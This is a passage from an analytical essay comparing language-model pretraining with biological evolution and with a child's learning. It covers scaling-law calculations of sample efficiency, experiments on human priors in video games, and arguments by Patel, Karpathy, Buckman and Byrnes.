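| 1,000 times | 7.3 times | 6.3 times |
| Infinite | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

If the gap is a factor of 250,000, a network the size of a brain would still need more than 50,000 times as much text as a child. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

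With the 2022 values of E = 1.69 and B = 410.7, the formula also predicts that an infinitely large network trained on a child's 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens, would have a loss of 3.9. That corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 1 in 48. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the predicted loss is 1.9, or about 1 in 7.

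### How far to trust the calculation

The factor of 8.5 applies only to compute-optimal models. Developers often train a smaller model on much more text, because small models are cheaper to run. This makes the size penalty larger relative to the data penalty, so a bigger network would save more text. For example, if the size penalty is three times the data penalty, an infinitely large network would need about 140 times less text (4^(1/0.28)). With the 2024 constants, it would need about 44 times less. Patel's factor is therefore too low for many actual models, but even these larger factors are far too small to explain the gap.

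A more serious problem is that the formula has to be applied far outside the range it was fitted to, where it can be badly wrong even if it fits well within that range. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. The brain has about 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest of these models had parameters, and a child hears less than a thirtieth of the smallest amount of text they used.

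It also assumes that a model sees each piece of text only once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as useful as the same amount of new text, after which the benefit fades. ELC-BERT was trained with 450 passes, which suggests that the benefit can last much longer with the right design.

The calculation estimates how much text a larger network would need to reach the same loss, but people never reach that loss. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, even GPT-2 probably predicts the next token better than people do. Reaching a low loss depends heavily on knowing names, dates and stock phrases, which children can do without. A learner might therefore understand language as well as a person while predicting text much less accurately than the target loss requires. This weakens the calculation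 as a limit on human-like learning, but it is not evidence that a large network would learn that way.

### Little text and plenty of computation

Until recently, developers had little reason to find out how well a model could learn from limited text, because they could collect more. That is changing as computing power grows faster than the supply of good text.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model could learn from 200 million tokens, about 1.5 times a child's 133 million, if computation were unlimited. With ordinary training, the model soon overfits, meaning it memorises its text and gets worse on new text. They countered this with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, and found that the best setting was about 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their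 predictions. They estimated that, with unlimited computation, their best method would match the baseline using about a fifth of the text.

The fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues found is not far from what the Chinchilla formula gives for very large networks, even though they also used repeated passes and averaging. Their figure already includes the savings from larger networks and repetition, so it can't be multiplied by the other savings.

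Models can also generate more training text from the text they have. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in a corpus, trained a model to write one from the other, and used it to write new documents for training. At equal training length, this gave up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that came from having 20 times as much real text. So ordinary training leaves some useful information in the text unused, such as what different documents on the same subject have in common. But the corpora were far larger than a child's, and the method recovered only part of a 20-fold advantage, which is much smaller than the 250,000-fold gap between models and children.

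Gwern makes the more radical argument that current training makes networks too good at memorising. In this account, a network quickly finds a patchwork of facts and shortcuts that fits its text, then makes only small adjustments that keep it close to that solution. Gwern argues that human brains forget most details because they keep reorganising until they find simpler rules that apply more widely.

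The main inspiration is an effect called grokking. When researchers train a small network on an arithmetic problem, it may first memorise every training example but fail on new ones. If they keep training it long after that, it sometimes starts to get new examples right too, because it has found a general method for the calculation. Weight decay makes this more likely.

To produce a similar change in a language model, Gwern would build a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, and train it on about 100 million varied, carefully chosen words. Training would repeatedly raise the learning rate to a high level to knock the network out of its current solution, then lower it to let the network settle into a hopefully better one, a process Gwern calls "catapulting".

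The amount of computation would not be a great obstacle. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, one pass over 133 million tokens with 100 trillion parameters comes to

6 × 100 trillion × 133 million ≈ 8 × 10^22 FLOP

A hundred passes would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training took. Memory would be harder to provide, since the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes at two bytes each. Finding settings that work could also take many failed runs.

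Nobody has tested the proposal at this scale, and Gwern presents it as speculation. He expects such a model to look like a failure for most of its training and to do badly on tests of factual knowledge even when training is finished. That would explain why developers haven't already found the method, but it also makes the idea hard to disprove, because a supporter can always say that a failed run stopped too early. Gwern therefore suggests starting with small networks and very hard arithmetic problems. If catapulting works, error on those problems should fall more steeply as training grows, even while the network is still worse than an ordinary one on easy problems.

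The essay argues that existing scaling laws don't apply to such an unusual way of training. That is a fair reply to Patel, whose calculation covers larger versions of current models trained in the current way. Kim and colleagues' results also point towards bigger networks, heavier regularisation (methods such as weight decay that discourage memorising) and more passes over the data, as Gwern recommends. But they got a fivefold saving without any sudden change, and that is no evidence that a saving of many thousandfold is achievable.

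### Where the inefficiency seems to lie

The experiments suggest that the speech children hear has no special order or wording that lets an ordinary network learn efficiently, and that a larger network trained in the ordinary way would probably save too little text to explain the gap. Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that children can choose what to look at and ask questions. In theory, a learner who picks its own examples needs far fewer. Gwern doubts that this explains much, because children often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times and explore new games almost at random. But Gwern may be underrating repetition, which helped the BabyLM winners.

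Patel argues that even after pretraining, models learn new skills less quickly than educated adults. Developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill, while an adult can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. If models needed trillions of tokens only to catch up with evolution, this gap should mostly disappear after pretraining.

Yet the same models can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its manual once. They learn quickly from information in their input, but slowly when gradient steps have to store it in their parameters. People can understand the manual and still remember it a month later. This suggests that much of the inefficiency comes from how training changes parameters, and not only from what a model lacks at the start. This evidence is not conclusive, because developers may use so many examples to make a skill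 extremely reliable, and people also need long practice for that.

A better learning rule in the brain would fit this pattern, but the argument for one is mostly by elimination. Researchers have proposed many rules that real neurons could follow, but according to Gwern, at best they match current training methods. The brain may use a rule that nobody has thought of, or it may use an ordinary one together with replay during sleep and priors that direct its attention.

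Innate priors therefore remain a plausible part of the answer, even though the compact ones researchers have tried in artificial networks gave much smaller savings. But we can't tell from the size of the gap how large that part is. For example, the acceleration in children's learning that Frank describes could come from a brain that matures on an inherited schedule, from skills the children picked up by listening, or from both, and they would have heard the same number of words in each case.

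## The argument that its scale makes training resemble evolution

A two-year-old can recognise dogs after meeting two of them, while a neural network may need thousands of pictures. People often cite this as proof that networks learn badly. A common reply is that evolution had prepared the child's brain for the task, whereas the network started with random numbers. The child's ancestors lived among wolves and other animals for millions of years, and those who were slow to recognise a wolf left fewer descendants.

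Applied to language models, this reply becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training uses far more data than a human lifetime provides.
2. A learner that starts from random parameters must first acquire what evolution gave the child.
3. Once trained, a model learns new tasks from a few examples, as people do.
4. Therefore training does evolution's work, and a human lifetime corresponds to what the model does with its input afterwards.

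### What its defenders have in mind

Buckman starts from four differences between people and networks. Networks have separate phases for training and use, while people learn as they go. Networks also need orders of magnitude more text than people do. A person can pick up a skill from an explanation, but fine-tuning a network takes a large dataset. And while human skills fade slowly, training a network on one skill can ruin its performance on another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

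All four look like defects if gradient descent corresponds to childhood, but Buckman thinks they look normal if it corresponds to evolution. Evolution is separate from the learning that follows it, takes a vast number of lives, and is slow to absorb anything new. It also involves forgetting, as when fish that live in dark caves for enough generations lose their sight.

Buckman adds that, under certain assumptions, evolution in the limit is gradient descent. Geneticists have a standard formula for a single trait such as height:

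change in the average per generation = genetic variance × slope of log fitness

This has the same form as a gradient step, with genetic variance in place of the learning rate. Selection climbs towards higher fitness, while training descends towards lower loss. But an engineer chooses the learning rate, whereas genetic variance depends on the heritable differences already in the population. If there are none, the trait can't change, however steep the slope.

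The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro use the analogy in a dispute about grammar. In Dutch, "dat is goed" ("that is good") can shrink to "das goed", but "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is") can't become "ik weet wat das". No parent explains this to a child. Noam Chomsky concluded from cases like this that children are born with some of the structure of grammar. His critics now point to language models, which write grammatical sentences without inheriting any such structure. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro answer that the models got their grammar from a process like evolution, so their success is not evidence for or against Chomsky's conclusion.

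Karpathy's remark about ghosts and animals simplifies his view. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) responds to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who wants machines to learn from experience, as a squirrel does, without first imitating human text. Karpathy replied that squirrels don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do that if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning system does.

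A network with billions of random parameters almost never does anything worth rewarding, so rewards can't teach it much. Engineers aren't going to rerun evolution, but they can train the network to imitate documents from the internet, which brings it to a point where rewards start to work. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". He is comparing what the two accomplish, and still thinks that pretraining is a different process that produces a different kind of mind.

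Amodei's position, that pretraining lies between evolution and human learning, is weaker still. In the February 2026 interview with Patel, he said the same of reinforcement learning. He called the difference in sample efficiency a puzzle, and guessed that it probably doesn't matter.

### More words than a childhood, fewer operations than evolution

A frontier model trains on far more text than a child hears. But evolution operated on a far larger scale than a human lifetime, and some arguments that training matches evolution in scale are mistaken.

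Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro state that a person would have to read continuously for 2,855 years to get through GPT-3's training text, and that this approaches an evolutionary timescale. They got the figure from ChatGPT. It assumes 300 billion words read at 200 words a minute, but GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which are shorter than words on average, so the answer should be about 2,100 years. Either figure is short for evolution, because even a useful gene variant can take many thousands of years to become common.

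The argument is stronger for newer models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus would take the same reader about 235,000 years, comparable to the tens or hundreds of thousands of years that van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro allow for the evolution of language. However, this compares one reader with a whole species. If 100,000 people shared the reading, they would finish in a little over two years.

They also write that a modern model goes through billions of parameter updates, more than the number of generations in the history of life. DeepSeek's run took at least 350,000 gradient steps, and although its smaller early batches would raise that count, the total would still be far below a billion. Animals alone have had between 120 million and 18 billion generations since the first neurons. The claim is therefore wrong by several orders of magnitude, unless one counts each parameter's change separately, and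 that count would not be comparable to generations.

A fairer test is to compare the corpus with all the language our ancestors heard. Suppose people have been talking for 200,000 years, in a population of 100,000, and each heard 100 million words. The time span and the population are rough guesses.

8,000 generations × 100,000 people × 100 million words = 8 × 10^16 words

The figure for the evolution of language is about 3,000 times DeepSeek's corpus, which is about 250,000 times what one child hears. On a logarithmic scale, the corpus is therefore closer to the evolution of language than to a childhood. A defender of the scale argument could reasonably cite this as support.

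Comparing only operations leads to the opposite conclusion, that training resembles a lifetime more than evolution. On the central estimate, the same run uses about ten times as many operations as the lifetime anchor and 16 orders of magnitude fewer than the evolution anchor.

So the amount of data alone can't establish the conclusion. The argument also needs a reason to think that the extra text does what evolution did, which the other two premises are meant to provide.

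(When Buckman describes evolution as compressing the sensory experience of our ancestors into DNA, that is true only in a very indirect sense, since hardly any of what they heard or saw reached the genome.)

### What happens to people without their priors

Prior knowledge plausibly makes people fast learners, and *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tests how much difference it makes. The researchers built a simple game with platforms, ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door. Players had to fetch the key and reach the door, but nobody told them so. The researchers then redrew the game in several ways, changing only the cues and keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

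| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
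| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone picked up the key before going to the door. When both were coloured blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. With all the visual cues masked, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The game was therefore probably harder than the 20-minute average suggests.

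Dubey and colleagues tested whether the masked games were simply harder for any learner by trying similar changes on a reinforcement learning program. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for programs of that time. Hiding what the objects were, where they were, or which surfaces would hold the player made no significant difference to the program, which had no prior expectations about keys or ladders. It took nearly twice as long when things that worked alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to the program's convolutional network, through which its engineers had given it a prior. The network's shared parameters build in the assumption that similar patterns mean similar things.

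The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much of the gap these priors explain. In one small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses or other inputs and the program needed about 4 million, a ratio of about 1,300. When the researchers replaced the familiar pictures with unfamiliar textures, people needed 6,500 and the program still needed about 4 million, so the ratio fell to about 600. Masking everything in the larger game slowed people elevenfold, which is a large effect but far less than a thousandfold.

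This is only part of what priors contribute, because the players kept many others. They still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves you left, and that games have goals. Rotating the game so that things fell sideways raised the time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys. The researchers also made a version with masked pictures, reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and found it extremely hard to finish themselves, even after playing hundreds of rounds of an earlier version.

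Priors can also make a player do worse. In another small game, 30 people assumed that a princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game before they found rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Inherited or learned in childhood

The game shows that people rely on priors they bring to a task. The scale argument also requires that those priors came from evolution, but the players could have acquired them during childhood.

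Some of what the players knew must have come from that childhood, because natural selection could not have favoured knowing that keys open doors or what an arrow key does. Other priors could have come from either evolution or childhood. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that infants treat objects as connected, bounded wholes by two months of age, sort things by similarity at three to five months, and get good at recognising individual objects at 18 to 24 months. Infants learn to tell a walkable step from a cliff at about 18 months. The priors that appear earliest were also the ones whose removal hurt players most.

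That order doesn't show whether infants inherit these priors or learn them. A two-month-old has spent hundreds of hours with its eyes open, which may be enough to learn something about objects. An ability that appears at 18 months may come from experience or from a brain that matures on an inherited schedule, as teeth do. With only four priors to rank, the match could also be a coincidence.

Testing younger players would show when each cue starts to help, but the same ambiguity would remain. Resolving it would require a player with a human brain and no experience, which is impossible. Karpathy's zebra is better evidence in this respect, since it has had only a few dozen minutes to learn. But it is evidence about running, and human babies take about a year to walk. We can't infer from it how much of a person's ability to read a contract was there at birth.

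A trained model has learned from text that keys open doors. If pretraining supplies both what children inherit and what they learn from experience, it corresponds to evolution and childhood together, and placing "birth" at the end of it makes little sense. Amodei's middle position fits this better than Buckman's does.

Grammar is a further difficulty for the second premise. The 2023 BabyLM winner also started from random parameters, and it learned most of the grammar in its test from a child's supply of words, 100 million, though it went over them hundreds of times. If a random network had to do evolution's work before it could learn a language, the model should have failed with so few words. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro therefore can't attribute its grammar to trillions of examples. It might still fail on subtler rules like the Dutch one, and they say the real test is constructions so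 rare that hardly any corpus contains them.

The small models did badly on world knowledge, which is hard to credit to evolution. The genome doesn't contain facts such as the capital of France, or much about which everyday situations are plausible. Models may therefore use a good part of their trillions of training tokens to learn things that people also have to learn.

### The cost of starting and the cost of one more skill

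The third premise is about what happens after training, and it depends on a distinction between two kinds of sample efficiency. Total efficiency counts all the data a learner has used since its random start. Marginal efficiency counts only the extra data it needs for one more task. If P is the data for pretraining, m the extra data per task, and k the number of tasks, then

average data per task = P ÷ k + m

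If P is DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens and m is a 1,000-token prompt with a few worked examples, the average is 33 trillion tokens per task for one task and 34,000 for a billion tasks. A model can thus use data very inefficiently in total but very efficiently for each additional task.

Defenders of the scale argument hold that the familiar comparison between models and people counts P for the model but not for the person, because evolution supplied the person's P long ago. If we leave out P for both, a good model looks much more like a person. Amodei described an early sign of this to Patel. Given a list of houses with their floor areas and prices, a model would fill in the missing price for the last one, in effect fitting a line through the others, although it had never seen that list.

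Patel objects that m is large too, since even a pretrained model needs examples from hundreds of experts for each new skill. Companies that sell training data advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic merger paperwork.

Patel's driving example is less useful here than the Word files example, in which the model has already been pretrained. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel calculates that even counting the 16 years of growing up, Waymo and Tesla have used three or four orders of magnitude more data. But to the extent that a driving network starts from random parameters, this is another comparison of totals, and it leaves evolution out of the teenager's total. The network also has to fit on a computer in the car, and smaller networks generally need more examples.

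The reply is that Patel is criticizing the wrong loop. On Buckman's mapping, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning belong with evolution because they change parameters by gradient steps. Human learning corresponds to in-context learning, where m can be as small as one manual. On this view, the complaint that gradient steps are a slow way to teach a skill applies to the counterpart of natural selection, not to the counterpart of human learning.

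The two loops differ so much in speed for mechanical reasons. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel compares how much a model stores per token in each loop. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it stores about 0.07 bits per token in its parameters. When it reads its input, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, 35 million times as much, which it can look up later. Karpathy compares the parameters to a hazy memory of something you read a year ago, and the input to working memory.

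The factor of 35 million is a ratio of storage space, not of amounts learned. A token of English carries perhaps 4 bits of information, so nearly all of those 320 kilobytes must be a convenient rearrangement of information already in the model's parameters or the rest of its input. The ratio still helps explain why a model can answer detailed questions about a chapter in its input but gives only roughly correct answers about a book from its training.

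### If models learn on the fly, why build the training environments?

In reply, Patel asked Amodei why companies spend so much on reinforcement learning environments if in-context learning is about to give us an agent that learns as efficiently as a person. These environments are practice versions of software such as Slack or a web browser. An agent that learned that efficiently could work out Slack on its first morning, so it wouldn't need to practice beforehand.

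Amodei answered that developers want varied environments so that the model will cope with software it has never practised on, not to teach it Slack in particular. He compared the environments to the text used for OpenAI's first two GPT models. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection, largely fiction, and getting better at it didn't help much with other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on pages from all over the web and began to generalise to things it hadn't seen. Reinforcement learning likewise began with mathematics contests, then moved on to code and many other tasks.

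This answer is coherent, and it leads to a prediction that Patel's view doesn't. As the range of environments grows, a model should need less practice with each new piece of software, until it does about as well on programs its developers left out of training as on those they included. If developers instead have to keep adding an environment for each product that customers use, Patel is right. The size of the market for environments doesn't show which view is right, because a company might also pay for practice to raise a model's reliability from 95 percent to 99.9 percent, and people practise for that reason too.

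Even if Amodei is right about this, "as people do" overstates what in-context learning covers. He mentions inputs of a million tokens, which is about 750,000 words, or what a toddler in the Denver recordings hears in two months. Someone training as a nurse or an electrician learns for years, and each year builds on the one before. A model can keep written notes between sessions, but it has to read them again each time, and its parameters don't change. So the premise holds well for tasks that fit into a long document, but rather badly for learning a profession.

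### Knowledge, or a way of getting it

We can grant all three premises in some form and still doubt, as Patel does, that training does the same work as evolution. In the conversation with Karpathy, Patel suggested that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. The genome is too small to hold that knowledge, with less than 0.2 percent of the storage capacity of DeepSeek's model.

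Karpathy thought this was a fair objection and answered it by distinguishing two effects of pretraining. As a network learns to predict internet text, it picks up many facts. It also develops internal circuits for following patterns and solving problems, including those behind in-context learning. Only the circuits resemble what evolution gave us. Karpathy suspects that the facts even get in the way, because models rely on them and do poorly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He would like researchers to remove the facts and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

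Buckman similarly concedes that engineers may be packing more into a model's parameters than biology packs into DNA. A reader of Buckman's essay replied that the parameter count is misleading, because networks are large mainly to make training tractable, and the real core is probably much smaller. The comparison with the genome would look much better if someone extracted such a core and found that it took up megabytes, but worse if the problem-solving turned out to be inseparable from the terabytes of facts.

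The analogy is also unclear about what corresponds to the genome. If training is evolution, the genome should be the parameters, since they are what training produces. Yet van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro also call the network's design a "digital genome", because it limits what training can find. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* likewise treats the design as the genome, but it compares training to learning within a lifetime.

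Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro propose a test of whether training has given a model something like the human endowment for language. If it has, the model should, like a child, need fairly little data to learn a real language that was missing from its corpus. It should also struggle with an invented language that breaks the rules all human languages share. A model that learned both equally well would still be a fast learner, but training would not have given it what evolution, on Chomsky's account, gave children.

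## The argument that quantity does not decide the analogy

Critics of the argument from scale say that the amount of text used in training doesn't establish what kind of process training is. Two processes can match in data, operations or number of steps and still differ in what they change, what feedback they use and what they keep. In the critics' view, these features determine which lessons from one process apply to the other.

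Suppose a breeder spends 5,000 hours selecting the calmest dogs over several generations, and a trainer spends 5,000 hours with one nervous puppy. Only the breeder's dogs will tend to have calmer puppies, and only the trainer's dog will know what "sit" means. Someone who knew just the number of hours couldn't predict either result.

| | Natural selection | Within-lifetime learning | Pretraining |
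|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome, which guides how a brain grows | Synapses, which do the brain's work | Parameters, which do the model's work |
| Feedback | The number of surviving offspring, one result per life | Surprise, pleasure, pain and other people's reactions, from moment to moment | The error on every token |
| What stays | Genes, but hardly anything the animal learned | Much of what the animal learned, until it forgets or dies | All the parameters, which each step hands to the next |

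Pretraining resembles a lifetime in every row. The comparison is less clear for reinforcement learning, because one score for a whole attempt gives almost as little information about what went right as a count of offspring does. But reinforcement learning still changes the parameters directly and keeps those changes.

### Engineers in evolution's place

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes, who researches neuroscience and AI safety, built a full analogy on features like these. He compares the human genome to the code engineers write to train a program to play Pac-Man, and within-lifetime learning to the training run. Nothing in the analogy corresponds to evolution, because engineers wrote the code on purpose.

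Byrnes was forecasting how people would build AGI, and he defined the analogy he rejected by three conditions, which must all hold:

- An automated outer search finds an inner algorithm.
- The search does most of the design work, so people may have no idea how the inner algorithm learns anything.
- The inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, without the search continuing to change it. (People can answer a hard question without first waiting for evolution to improve their descendants.)

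He thought AGI might well meet two of these conditions but probably not all three. One reason is that the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but didn't breed aircraft, and people invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves.

Byrnes thinks there is a good reason for that. Automated search works best for programs that need little compute to run and are extremely complicated. A program that recognises objects in photographs can run thousands of times a second, and it has to capture details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks, that nobody could write out by hand. A learning algorithm may run for weeks on a supercomputer, but it rests on a few general principles, such as that things seen once are likely to appear again. So it makes sense for people to design the learning algorithm and use it to find the details.

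Byrnes added that an algorithm found by search would run slowly. If a network consists mostly of matrix multiplications and the task requires sorting a list, the network has to imitate sorting through multiplication, while an ordinary program can sort directly. He expected this to slow the algorithm by orders of magnitude. One commenter expected a slowdown well below tenfold if engineers chose a network design that suited the hardware.

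This argument about structure also relies on quantities. If a new learning algorithm has to run for a month before anyone can tell whether it is good, ten years of consecutive trials give 120 results. Byrnes thinks so little feedback could tune a few settings in a human-designed algorithm but could not produce one from scratch. Evolution had about 25 billion lives in the human line as trials. Quantities can therefore show that developers can't run enough trials to repeat evolution, even if quantities can't show what kind of process an existing training run is.

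### When the evolution analogy would hold

Byrnes also described the kind of AI for which the evolution analogy might work. Training would have to produce a model that already knew a great deal about the world and could keep building new knowledge indefinitely without further changes to its parameters. He knew of no animal like this, because in his view newborns have instincts but no web of connected knowledge. But such a system must be possible in principle, since a perfect copy of an adult's brain would start out that way.

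Byrnes had two doubts about whether developers would produce a model that is good at learning from its input. First, a model trained to read a biology textbook and answer a quiz can pass either because it already knows biology or because it learns from the book, and the more biology it already knows, the less it gains from being good at learning. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome was too small to store that much knowledge. Second, developers would have to solve the same problem twice. Gradient descent would build up knowledge in the parameters, and the model would then need some other method, which nobody had designed, to build up knowledge from its input.

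GPT-3 had the stored knowledge but could process only about 2,000 tokens at a time. Newer models can process a million and keep written notes, so by Byrnes's conditions the evolution analogy fits language models better now than it did in 2021.

How much better depends on whether notes can replace changes to the parameters. Byrnes's example is a new bicycle mechanic, who soon knows thousands of connected details, such as how a loose chain looks and how it feels to the rider, and recalls the right one when it is needed. Byrnes doubted that notes could work like this. A commenter thought they could, and suggested that an AI might learn linear algebra by editing an external memory.

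*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives Byrnes some support. In its idealised model, in-context learning with fixed parameters cannot separate situations that the parameters do not distinguish, but changing the parameters for a task can. This limit may rarely matter, however, for a model that already makes very fine distinctions.

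Another commenter, who favoured the evolution analogy, said they would change their mind if developers simply left ordinary gradient descent running while people used the model, because training would then look more like the way people acquire skills during their lives.

### What the commenters objected to

Some readers thought Byrnes had underrated automated search. One pointed to a 2021 experiment by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Byrnes answered that the researchers had deliberately made their search language broad enough to express known methods. The search supplied one short formula within thousands of lines of code that people had written. That is a good answer for this experiment, but it makes the difference between tuning a design and inventing one a matter of degree.

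GPT-3 was a harder case, because nobody had designed its in-context learning. Byrnes conceded in a note added to the essay that GPT-3 could count as a learning algorithm found by automated search, though he didn't think it was the right kind for AGI. The commenter who raised this agreed that research on learning to learn had gone slowly, but took the slow progress to mean that a fully automated approach might need 10^33 operations instead of 10^28. The lower figure is 20 times the estimate for Grok 4's training run, and the higher is 2 million times that estimate.

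A third objection was that Byrnes's table had no row for evolution. The commenter suggested adding one that compared evolution to code libraries competing over thousands of days in industry and research. Byrnes's 2025 essay *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* includes a row for evolution, but compares it only to an automated search for a handful of settings.

Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, give the row much more weight. Laboratories test many designs, keep those that score well on benchmarks and improve them further, so benchmark scores serve as the measure of fitness. Chemla and Nefdt estimate that millions of models have been tested, but they get this figure by multiplying rough guesses. They conclude that a model's grasp of grammar tells us little about whether children need innate help, because engineers selected the design for its skill with language. Van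 Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reached much the same conclusion about grammar by treating training as evolution. Chemla and Nefdt instead compare evolution to the selection of designs, and their argument doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

### Changing the amount and nothing else

One way to test whether quantity decides the analogy is to change it while holding everything else fixed.

A child who read ten trillion words at one word a second, without sleeping, would take about 317,000 years, during which more than 12,000 generations of other people would live and die. The child would still have one genome and one brain, and every word would act directly on that brain. This would be within-lifetime learning, even though the child would have read thousands of times more than anyone ever has.

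A population of 100 small worms would evolve if a breeder selected among them for a thousand generations, even though their nervous systems would perform little computation. If each worm lives for 12 days and its nervous system performs 10^4 FLOP/s, as Cotra assumed, all the worms together perform about 10^15 FLOP. On the central estimate, a human brain does that in one second.

Researchers have come close to the worm example with language models. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes small models that copied themselves with heritable variation, which satisfies a Darwinian definition of life. Some populations had a mutation rate of zero, so they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. If models passed on traits they had acquired, the paper would call the process Lamarckian. Dalla Riva similarly applies a theory of evolution to lineages of models only if they have heredity,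 variation and selection, none of which is a quantity.

Finally, imagine that a developer runs the same training code on 100 million tokens and then on 10 trillion. The long run passes 100 million tokens after 0.001 percent of its text. If the short run were like a childhood and the long one like evolution, the long run would have to change from one into the other after that point, even though the program does the same thing throughout.

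These examples are a good answer to the claim that enough tokens turn learning into evolution. But they keep the mechanism fixed by design, so naturally the kind of process stays the same. They also don't show that the same lessons apply at every scale, since advice on raising a ten-year-old might be useless for someone who has been reading for 317,000 years.

### What a larger amount can change

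More data can let experience override what a learner started with. In a simple statistical model, a prior counts as much as some number of observations, *a*. After *n* real observations, the share of the learner's estimate that comes from experience is

n ÷ (a + n)

If the prior carries as much weight as 1,000 observations, experience accounts for 9 percent of the estimate after 100 observations and 99 percent after 100,000. So even if a child and a model followed the same learning rule, the child would rely much more on its initial expectations. This matters when applying lessons from upbringing to models, since some of those lessons may work only because children start out ready to learn from approval.

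However, data can override only expectations that a learner can give up. More text doesn't change the loss function, for example, because the engineers fixed it in advance.

A longer run may also produce an inner learner that a shorter one lacks. The circuits behind in-context learning seem to form only after billions of tokens, so the developer's run on 100 million tokens would probably end before they formed, while the run on 10 trillion would produce them. Although the training process is the same, only the longer run produces something that could correspond to a newborn ready to learn. This is the best reply to the thought experiments, because the evolution analogy requires an inner learner.

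But more training doesn't always strengthen in-context learning. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) cites experiments in which in-context learning appeared early, then faded as the model stored the answers in its parameters. The paper compares this to how animals can either adapt during their lives or inherit a fixed trait. The outcome might depend on whether each input contains enough information to identify the task and whether the task stays the same from one input to the next, and the paper examines both. If the task never changes, a model doesn't need to learn from its input. So the number of training tokens isn't enough to predict whether an inner learner will form and last.

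### Structure is open to dispute too

If quantity doesn't settle which analogy applies, structure may not either, because a training process can match evolution in some features and a human lifetime in others.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with a method inspired by selection. Their program makes 30 copies of a model, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters and gives each copy one score for its answers. It then updates the original model:

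new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × average of (score × noise)

Noise that led to high scores is therefore given more weight. Qiu and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. It raised the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters from 10 percent to 60.5 percent, while the best result with gradient-based reinforcement learning was 32.5 percent. The feedback resembles natural selection, but the method changes parameters directly and starts from a pretrained model, so the model doesn't have to grow from a genome or learn from scratch.

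Selection and gradient descent can even amount to the same thing. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a program that makes random changes to a single network. It always keeps a change that lowers the loss, and it sometimes keeps one that raises it. For very small changes, they proved that the average movement per trial is

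−(βσ²/2) × gradient

where σ is the typical size of a change and β sets how strictly the program rejects harmful ones. This is gradient descent with added noise, and it doesn't need a population.

The proof is about averages, though, and doesn't show how fast the method works. Halving σ cuts the useful movement to a quarter but the random movement only to half, so when a program makes tiny changes, most of its movement is random. Quantity matters here because it determines whether the method works at all. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining this way takes large populations, although 30 copies were enough for Qiu and colleagues' fine-tuning.

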